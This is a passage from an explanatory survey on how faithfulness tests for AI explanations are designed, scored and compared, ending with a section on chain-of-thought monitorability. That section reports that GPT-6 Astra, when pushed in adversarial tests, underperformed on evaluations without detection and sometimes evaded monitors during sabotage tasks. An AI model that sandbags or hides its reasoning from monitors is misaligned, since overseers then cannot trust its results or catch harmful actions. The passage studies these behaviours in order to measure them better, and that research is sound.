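Random numbers can stand in for importance scores, but random text isn't an explanation of anything. For free-text explanations, Zaman and Srivastava instead create two versions of a model that should give the same answer for different reasons. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* calls the resulting measure causal diagnosticity. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", the procedure is:

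1. Give one version of the model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No".
2. Write an explanation to fit each version: "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer".
3. Take one version, say the first, and run a faithfulness test on both explanations.
4. Record 1 if the explanation about the researcher scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 if it scores lower.
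5. Average the results over many questions.

The study uses four tasks of this kind.

| Task | Question | Facts given to one version | Facts given to the other | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
| Analogies | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | Paris is the capital of France | Lyon is the capital, but Paris is a French city | France |
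| Counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apple is a fruit and dog is an animal | Dog is a fruit and apple is an animal | 2 |
| Several steps | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has 3 and Eastwood has 7 | Baldwin has 4 and Eastwood has 7 | No |

In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava "edit" a model by putting the new fact at the start of its prompt, so both versions have the same weights. They used two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and graded six tests. CC-SHAP appears twice in the results because it applies both to chain of thought and to explanations written after the answer. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen and the second for Gemma.

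| Test | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Truncation | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
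| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The filler tokens test was the only one to beat chance on every task with both models. On multi-step questions, no other chain-of-thought test scored above 0.55. These questions are hard for the tests partly because the two explanations share most of their words and reasoning.

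Simulatability's scores of 0.50 result from the test's design. The simulator, a smaller language model, answers the original question using the explanation. Both explanations support the same answer, so the simulator almost always gives the same answer with either one, and they tie. The simulatability tests described earlier use altered inputs, which could distinguish these explanations. For example, someone who read that Rihanna is a researcher would predict a different answer to "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" than someone who read that she is a lawyer. The scores of 0.50 are therefore weak evidence about those tests.

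### How the scoring rules changed the verdict

The first version of the study, from February 2025, was much bleaker. Zaman and Srivastava reported that all the tests often failed to beat chance, and that paraphrase was the most reliable. In the version published that November, filler tokens ranked first and paraphrase was one of the weakest. Both versions used the same models and tasks, but the scoring had changed in two ways.

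First, a tie now counts as half instead of a failure. This raised simulatability from 0.08 or less to about 0.50. It also shrank the apparent advantage of continuous scores over binary ones. Continuous scores record how far the model's confidence falls, while binary scores record only whether the answer changes. With Qwen on the fact questions, the binary filler test went from 0.01 to 0.50, while the continuous one stayed at about 0.83. Zaman and Srivastava still find that continuous scores are generally better. Those scores were ahead in 12 of 16 comparisons, and three of the four exceptions involved the paraphrase test.

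The other change was to keep the sign of the effect, which the first version ignored. Suppose that replacing the fitting explanation with dots lowers the model's confidence in its answer from 0.98 to 0.95, and that replacing the other explanation raises it from 0.60 to 0.95. Without the sign, the scores are 0.03 and 0.35, so the wrong explanation scores higher. Keeping the sign changes the second score to −0.35, so the fitting explanation scores higher. For Gemma on the fact questions, the filler test's result rose from 0.28 to 0.89. Counting ties as half could have raised it to 0.64 at most, so the sign probably accounts for much of the rise.

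Keeping the sign is sensible, because an explanation that makes the model less sure of its answer is probably not the reason for that answer. But neither rule is part of what "faithful" means, and together they reversed the study's main finding.

Some of the remaining scores are too far below 0.5 to be due to chance. Zaman and Srivastava repeated four of the tests on three sizes of Qwen2.5. On the counting task, the filler test scored 0.66, 0.94 and 0.90 from the smallest model to the largest, and the paraphrase test scored 0.39, 0.12 and 0.14. At each size the two scores add up to about 1.05. An explanation scores higher on the filler test if editing it lowers confidence a lot, and higher on the paraphrase test if editing it lowers confidence only a little. The nearly constant sum suggests that both tests mainly measure how much any edit disturbs the model, as Parcalabescu and Frank's data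 also suggested. There was no consistent trend with model size across the four tasks.

### What the best test rewards

The filler test replaces each character of the explanation with three dots. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation with just three dots, and diagnosticity rose for both models on all four tasks, to between 0.66 and 0.96. This variant has an odd property. Once the explanation has become three dots, nothing of it remains, so the model's confidence is the same whichever explanation the tester started with. If that confidence is *d*, and the model's confidence in the same answer is *a* with the fitting explanation and *b* with the other, the difference between the two scores is

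(*a* − *d*) − (*b* − *d*) = *a* − *b*

The dots cancel out, so if both explanations lead to the same answer, the test ranks higher the one that leaves the model more confident.

In the main experiment, the new fact stays in the prompt throughout. One explanation repeats that fact and the other contradicts it, so it would be unsurprising if the model were more confident after the first. The high scores may therefore show only that the test can detect whether an explanation is consistent with the prompt, which is easier than detecting what the model relied on. Two further experiments with Qwen provide evidence on this.

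| Conditions for the filler test | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt, explanation written by the researchers | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| New fact edited into the weights, explanation written by the researchers | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | not tested |
| New fact in the prompt, explanation written by the model | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

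When the fact was in the model's weights rather than the prompt, the explanation had nothing there to agree with, and the filler test fell to chance on two of the three tasks. On the model's own explanations, which are the ones people read, the test was close to chance on all four tasks.

Neither comparison is fully reliable, because the edits don't always work. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often each edited version gave the fitting explanation a higher probability than the other. With the fact in the prompt, this happened nearly always for the fact questions but less than half the time for the analogies, perhaps because the models had already learned the capitals too well. They therefore call the analogy results unreliable, and these include the most striking figures in the main table, 0.32 and 0.94 for CC-SHAP. Editing the weights worked better for analogies and counting but much worse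 for facts. Failed edits could therefore explain the fall to 0.50 on facts, but they explain the fall on counting less convincingly. On analogies and counting, the model's own explanations often left out the edited fact, so in many of those pairs neither explanation may have been more faithful than the other.

### Whether the edits fix the reasoning

A model can also find a sentence more probable without using it to answer. One question in the benchmark is whether P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book was *The Hunger Games*. An edited version of the model learns that Wodehouse died in 1978 and that the book came out in 2008. It could answer "no" by comparing those dates, or by associating Wodehouse with a much earlier period, without using the date of his death. In the second case, an explanation that cites 1978 is no more faithful than one that cites another year, so a test should score them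 equally. The benchmark would give a test that did so only half a mark.

The fact questions are less exposed to this problem, because a model that knows Rihanna as a singer has little reason to answer "No" except the new fact. Even then, the model might need only to know that she has some other occupation. The edits make it likely, but not certain, that the two versions reason differently.

The method also works only for tests that can score an explanation supplied from outside, one example at a time. The insertion test, which Zaman and Srivastava included in the first version of the study but later dropped, doesn't qualify because the model has to write a new explanation after each edit. The hint test, which is among the most widely used tests of reasoning models, doesn't qualify for the same reason.

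Work from 2026 hasn't filled that gap. Zaman and Srivastava report that many chains of thought that fail a hint test pass other tests, and for some models more than half do. This shows that the tests disagree, but not which of them is right. Jia and colleagues grade new measures against the hint test. One measure ranked two models in the opposite order from the hint test, but the error could be in either the measure or the hint test.

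### Grading without known explanations

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) try to avoid the circularity altogether in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. Their framework, MetaQuantus, checks two properties of a test without determining which explanation is faithful. The test's results should stay much the same after a trivial change, such as a little noise in the input or the model's weights, and they should change after a disruptive one.

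A test that fails either check is hard to trust, whatever theory of faithfulness a researcher holds. But these are only necessary conditions, much like the axioms for explanation methods, so a test could meet both and still measure something other than faithfulness, such as how concentrated the importance scores are. Without explanations of known faithfulness, researchers can show that a test is steady and responsive, but not that it responds to faithfulness.

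### Searching for the best score

If a test measured faithfulness, the explanation with the highest score would be the most faithful, and a researcher could find it by search. Zhou and Shah (2023) call this property solvability in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They ask why anyone would use a method such as LIME, which doesn't optimize the test score, when a beam search can look directly for the ranking with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. They report that the search finds explanations that score well on these measures.

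Anyone who wants to know which removals lower the output fastest should prefer this search to a method that only approximates the answer, because the search runs the actual model and its ranking is correct. But the ranking should not be read as a general account of the model. For the example sentence, no ranking is best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a search for each returns a different answer, and the researcher still has to choose between the tests. The winning score is also no longer evidence of faithfulness, because the search would have maximised it even if the test were a bad one.

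Search changes the explanation while leaving the model alone, but a developer who controls the model can instead change the model and keep the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* did this to raise the comprehensiveness scores of random rationales without improving the rationales.

Such a change can leave ordinary use unaffected. Suppose a developer adds a step to the invented classifier that recognises text with missing words and gives it a score of 0.50. The classifier still treats complete reviews exactly as before. But deleting any single word from the example sentence, such as "film", now lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.50, so every word has a comprehensiveness of 0.45, the best possible value.

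The altered classifier does respond when "film" is missing, but this is weak support for "film" as an accurate explanation, because the classifier responds in the same way to the loss of any word, and no user who submits complete reviews will ever see the effect. Comprehensiveness therefore can't separate "great" or "truly" from a word chosen at random on this classifier. Every pair ties, and with ties counted as half, comprehensiveness has a diagnosticity of exactly 0.5 here, however well it did on the models that Chan and colleagues used.

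## Why do the tests disagree, and what can then be said about progress?

If two tests disagree about an explanation, one of them may be wrong, but they may also be measuring different things. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement:

- **Rival concepts.** One person might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. Another might ask only whether removing the cited words lowers the model's score. They disagree about which facts about the model matter.
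- **Different specifications of one incomplete requirement.** Two people might agree that an explanation must make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour. But one takes "because of 'great'" to mean that the word is enough for the output, and the other takes it to mean that the output needs the word.
- **Errors in measuring one quantity.** Two testers might both want a word's average effect over all the groups of words it could join, but each tries a different random sample of groups.

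If tests disagree because of errors, better measurement can fix them, and testers can check whether their results converge as they collect more data. If the tests' specifications differ, more data won't help, because testers have to decide which claim matters for their intended use. If the concepts differ, testers have to argue about what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues think that differing specifications best explain the disagreement between standard tests of importance scores and rationales.

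### A test in three parts

They describe a test by three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment is the mark that the tester gives to the model's response on each of them. The aggregation is the rule that combines the marks into one result. In symbols,

faithfulness of *e* = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where *e* is the explanation, ν is the distribution of comparisons, ω is one comparison, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. Larger values are always better, so they reverse the sign of tests such as sufficiency. For the example sentence, with its score of 0.95, the two best-known tests look like this:

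| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency, with its sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The sentence without the rationale | The rationale alone |
| Assessment | Original score minus new score | New score minus original score |
| Aggregation | Mean (of one mark) | Mean (of one mark) |
| Result for "great" | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15 |
| Result for "truly" | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 | 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45 |

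Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. AOPC differs from comprehensiveness only in its comparisons, because it removes several sets of features in turn. PGI alters the highest-scoring features and measures the size of the change in the model's score, ignoring its direction. A word whose removal raises the model's score therefore improves an explanation's result on PGI but worsens it on comprehensiveness. Faithfulness correlation also differs in its aggregation, because it correlates predicted and actual changes instead of averaging marks.

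They argue that rival concepts of faithfulness don't explain the disagreement, because all eight tests check explanations against the same kind of fact, the model's scores on particular inputs. The tests differ in the claim that the tester attributes to the explanation. They also argue that measurement error doesn't explain the disagreement, because the formulas define different quantities, however accurately anyone computes them. Their proof that the tests can rank explanations differently uses a model with four features whose scores are known exactly, so nothing has to be estimated. One set of importance scores does best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and a third on comprehensiveness.

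A further argument, independent of the eight tests, is that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and a bare list of words or numbers isn't one. An importance score could be a prediction of the effect of removing a feature, or just the feature's place in a ranking. Someone has to specify the claim before testing it, and the general requirement of accuracy doesn't determine which claim to specify.

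This second argument is stronger. The first partly reflects how Shanklin and colleagues chose the eight tests. Their framework admits only assessments that use the model's scores, which rules out tests of internal computation, so it is not surprising that the eight agree about which facts matter. The framework also assumes a fixed model, which excludes ROAR because ROAR retrains the model. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly, and they leave open whether some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, are matters of specification or of measurement.

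### Beyond importance scores and rationales

Some tests from other families also fit the three-part description. In a simulatability test, the altered inputs are the comparisons, each correct prediction earns a mark, and accuracy is the aggregate. Subtracting the simulator's accuracy without the explanation doesn't change which explanation ranks higher. But the simulator makes its own mistakes, so measurement error matters more. Completeness fits too, because it compares the sum of the importance scores with the change in output between the input and a single baseline.

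Robustness and human perception tests can't specify what it means for an explanation to be accurate about the model, because their formulas don't contain the model's output. Token-level F1 compares a rationale with the words people marked, and max-sensitivity compares explanations with each other. When these tests conflict with sufficiency or comprehensiveness, the simplest reason is that human perception tests measure plausibility and robustness tests measure stability, rather than faithfulness.

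Disagreement about what faithfulness means arises again with tests of internal steps. The invented classifier's formula and the lookup table give identical scores on every input, so no test in Shanklin and colleagues' framework can separate them. This is a problem only for people who think that faithfulness concerns the steps and not just the behaviour. They will want a different kind of test, such as comparing a proposed circuit with one that researchers built into the network. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that most tests of free-text explanations measure only self-consistency is part of the same dispute. Choosing a use for the explanation may not settle that dispute.

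Hint tests combine at least two of these sources of disagreement. Young attributes the gap between counting mentions of a hint and counting reasons to a difference in what his classifiers measure, not to measurement error. That is mostly a difference in specification. But in one of his examples, a model writes that answer D is "most consistent with the expected format", and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classifies this as a reference to a hint in the question's metadata. If the phrase refers to something else, the judge has made an ordinary error. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each source.

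### One sentence, several claims

The invented classifier's scores are exact, so it shows how much the tests can disagree because of specification alone. The table lists the tests' verdicts on "great" and "truly" in "Truly great film, I love it". For tests that apply to importance scores, the verdict listed for "great" is on the Shapley values, which rank that word joint first, and the verdict listed for "truly" is on the leave-one-out scores, which rank that word first.

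| Test | Claim about the word | "great" | "truly" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | It is enough for the output | 0.15 | 0.45 | "great" |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | It is needed for the output | 0 | 0.15 | "truly" |
| Predictive power, cut-off 0.6 | It is predictive of the label after deletions | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | "great" |
| Predictive power, cut-off 0.9 | It is predictive of the label after deletions | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | "truly" |
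| Completeness (axiomatic) | It has the largest share of the total | Scores sum to 0.45, as required | Scores sum to 0.15 | "great" |
| Robustness, "love" replaced by "like" | It stays important in similar sentences | Scores move by 0.27 | Scores move by 0.45 | "great" |
| White-box | It is in the model's rule | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Human perception (F1) | It is convincing | 0.67 | 0 | "great" |

All eight rows are correct. "Great" is enough to raise the score from 0.50 to 0.80, but reaching 0.95 also requires "truly". The rows conflict only if we read each one as a verdict on which word is the more faithful explanation.

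Five rows favor "great" and two favor "truly", but that count isn't meaningful. "Truly" would gain another row if the table included polarity consistency, or a white-box answer key that requires the output to change when the top word is deleted. The row for human perception doesn't involve the classifier. The better choice depends on whether the reader wants to know which single word would support a positive label, which is "great", or which single deletion would lower the score, which is "truly".

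### Reasons for refusing credit

Real settings can narrow the choice of claim, as Shanklin and colleagues show with the notices that US lenders send to people they refuse. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons given to match the factors scored, and forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Lenders need not explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lawmakers wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

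In 2022, Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, for which the bank later filed a patent application:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile of an approved applicant.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two profiles' scores among the factors.
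4. List the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this procedure as a test. For notices of a fixed length, choosing the largest shares is the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. They then ask whether the setting justifies two of the choices built into the test.

The first choice is which reference profile to compare the applicant with. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. The official interpretation gives a similar example, comparing the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. The notice's educational purpose also favours a reference close to the boundary, because it shows the applicant where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their illustration uses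 a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. The law supports the closer reference but does not require it, since the official interpretation also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants.

The second choice is how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of the available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Log-odds are a rescaled probability, and higher is worse for the applicant. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

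| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent inquiries, but correcting the utilisation figure alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of these. If that figure were wrong in the records, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

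Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve doesn't always work, though. If either bad factor were enough to trigger the penalty, correcting only one would change nothing, so both would score zero. Leave-one-out scores have the same problem with "great" and "love". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports one kind of reference but doesn't settle how to treat interactions. They leave the assessment and aggregation for future work, so several choices remain open even in a case with a statute, official guidance and a stated purpose.

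### A recommendation for every setting

Lyu and colleagues give more general advice. They recommend axiomatic tests, white-box tests, and predictive power tests that use either no simulator or a model as the simulator. Ideally, an evaluation would include more than one of these. They leave out human simulators, who find it hard to set aside their own view of the right answer. They also leave out robustness, human perception and perturbation-based tests.

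Leaving out perturbation-based tests conflicts with Shanklin and colleagues' approach, since most of the eight tests they analyse belong to that family. Lyu and colleagues object to the family mainly because it treats leave-one-out as the ground truth. That objection is much weaker when a developer makes claims only about what deleting a word would do.

Running several of the recommended tests helps to find failures. A method that ignores the model's weights, cannot find a planted cue and does not help a simulator is a poor candidate for almost any purpose. The tests are less useful for choosing between two methods that pass them. For "great" and "truly", the axiomatic result depends on the axiom, the predictive result on the cut-off, and the white-box result on the answer key. A tester can use Lyu and colleagues' list to eliminate bad explanations, then choose among the rest according to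 the explanation's purpose.

### How a conflict can look like progress

Lyu and colleagues observe that researchers typically evaluate faithfulness with a single method. Suppose one paper starts from a method that names "great", proposes one that names "truly", and reports that comprehensiveness has risen from 0 to 0.15. A second paper starts from "truly", proposes a method that names "great", and reports that sufficiency has improved from 0.45 to 0.15. Both papers correctly report an improvement, even though the second returns to the explanation that the first replaced.

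This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher who thinks of an explanation as a list of needed words will naturally design a method to find such words and choose a test that rewards finding them. The remedy is to report the other test as well. If the new method scores better on both tests, the claim of progress no longer depends on which interpretation of the explanation the researcher prefers.

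Another mistake is to treat a necessary condition for faithfulness as proof of it. A method that used to fail weight randomisation and now passes has improved, because its explanations now depend on the model's weights. But a method can pass this sanity check and still be unfaithful, and once every serious method passes, the test can't show further progress.

A rate can also change because the test or the judge has changed. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. In 2026, Young reported rates of 74.8% and 94.8% for the same family of models. A plot of the lowest and highest figures by year would show a rise of 56 percentage points.

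Young's two figures come from the same 1,193 responses, so the 20-point gap between them is due entirely to the classifier. The 36-point gap between the earlier study's 39% and Young's 74.8% is harder to explain. Both rates came from judges based on Claude Sonnet, and Young took his five categories of hint from the earlier study, which also used a sixth. But the mix of hints, the prompts, the model version and the judge itself were different, and any of these could have changed the rate. Young says the three figures measure different constructs and don't contradict each other. That describes his own two figures well, but the later version of the model may really acknowledge hints more often than the version that scored 39%.

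### Whether a model has become harder to monitor

OpenAI reported a decline on 3 September 2026, in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which stated that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Monitorability* is how accurately a monitor, usually another model, can predict a property of an AI system's actions, where the experimenter chooses the property. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts this definition from Guan and colleagues and distinguishes three kinds of property: why the model gave an answer, what steps it took, and what its output is like.

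Monitorability is close to predictive power, with the monitor acting as the simulator. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness. If a model writes that it will copy the expected outputs into a program, and then misdescribes how it found them, a monitor can catch the cheating even though part of the reasoning is unfaithful. Conversely, a monitor couldn't use a faithful account written in a notation that nobody can read.

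OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI says the evidence of evasion comes largely from such adversarial tests. It also says that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

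The decline also appears when OpenAI doesn't ask the model to hide. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model's system card, the longer safety document, as reporting a decrease on the company's standard monitorability evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* includes a second quotation, which reports the decrease across most output lengths. Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so a model could become less monitorable just by writing less. But because the decrease appears across most lengths, shorter output is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

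OpenAI compared two of its own models on the same evaluations, so the result is fairly strong evidence that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol on the properties tested. It doesn't show how Astra compares with another company's model. It is also only indirect evidence about faithfulness, since a model may leave something out of its reasoning because it no longer needs to write it down.

Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that safety scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI reran some earlier models for this reason. Comparing developers would require at least as much care.

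Shared test cases are the easiest part. Guan and colleagues have released theirs, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used them to compare two Google models, which turned out to be about equally monitorable. The scoring rule also has to match. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses Guan and colleagues' g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies the share of guilty cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score from a benchmark called MonitorBench:

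score = min(share of successful altered runs that the monitor flags / *R*, 1)

Here the tester has altered the input to help the model succeed, and *R* is the smallest share of the successes that could be due to the alteration. If *R* is 0.5, a monitor that flags 40% of the successful runs scores 0.8. A monitor that flags everything scores a perfect 1 by this formula but 0 by g-mean², because it also flags every case it should clear. Two developers could therefore report opposite results for the same monitor and the same responses.

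A monitorability score depends on the monitor as well as the model. The monitor might read only the reasoning, only the actions, or all the messages, and a developer that upgrades its monitor could report better monitorability for an unchanged model. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates an ideal monitor from a practical one for a similar reason. It also subtracts what a monitor could predict from the prompt alone. If a monitor is 90% accurate with the reasoning and 85% accurate without it, the reasoning adds only 5 percentage points.

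*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) listed how to evaluate monitorability among the field's open questions. Researchers now have several methods but haven't agreed on a common one. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. To make trends comparable, such a standard would have to specify the property being tested, the test cases, the monitor and what it reads, the scoring rule, and whether the tester tells the model to evade detection. Some of the cases would need to stay secret, because developers can train a model to do well on a test they know.

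### What to report

Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing a test's specification together with the reasons for choosing it. Lyu and colleagues ask researchers to define faithfulness before testing, to state where the test's assumptions fail, and to separate the quality of the explanation from the ability of the model. For the invented classifier, a short entry that follows this advice might read:

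| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Great" is enough to keep the score high |
| Reason for testing this claim | The user wants to know which single word would support the label |
| Comparison | "Great" alone, with every other word deleted |
| Assessment | New score minus original score |
| Aggregation | None for one sentence; for a dataset, the mean, with the number of reviews and how the tester chose them |
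| Result | −0.15 |
| Rival under the same settings | "Truly", −0.45 |
| Known limits | A one-word review may be out of distribution; "love" would do equally well |

A reader who wants to know which words were needed can see that this result doesn't answer their question. Anyone testing a new method can repeat the comparison exactly and run the old method alongside the new one.

If a language model is the judge, the entry should also give its version and full prompt. Young recommends applying at least two classifiers to the same responses and reporting the range. For a hint test, readers need to know how many answers the hint changed.

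When researchers publish the models' responses, others can run a new judge on the old data and tell whether a change in scores comes from the model or from the test. Young released the responses from his study, along with every classifier's verdicts. Running Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge on all 10,276 responses cost him $48.99, so cost is rarely a good reason to report only one judge.
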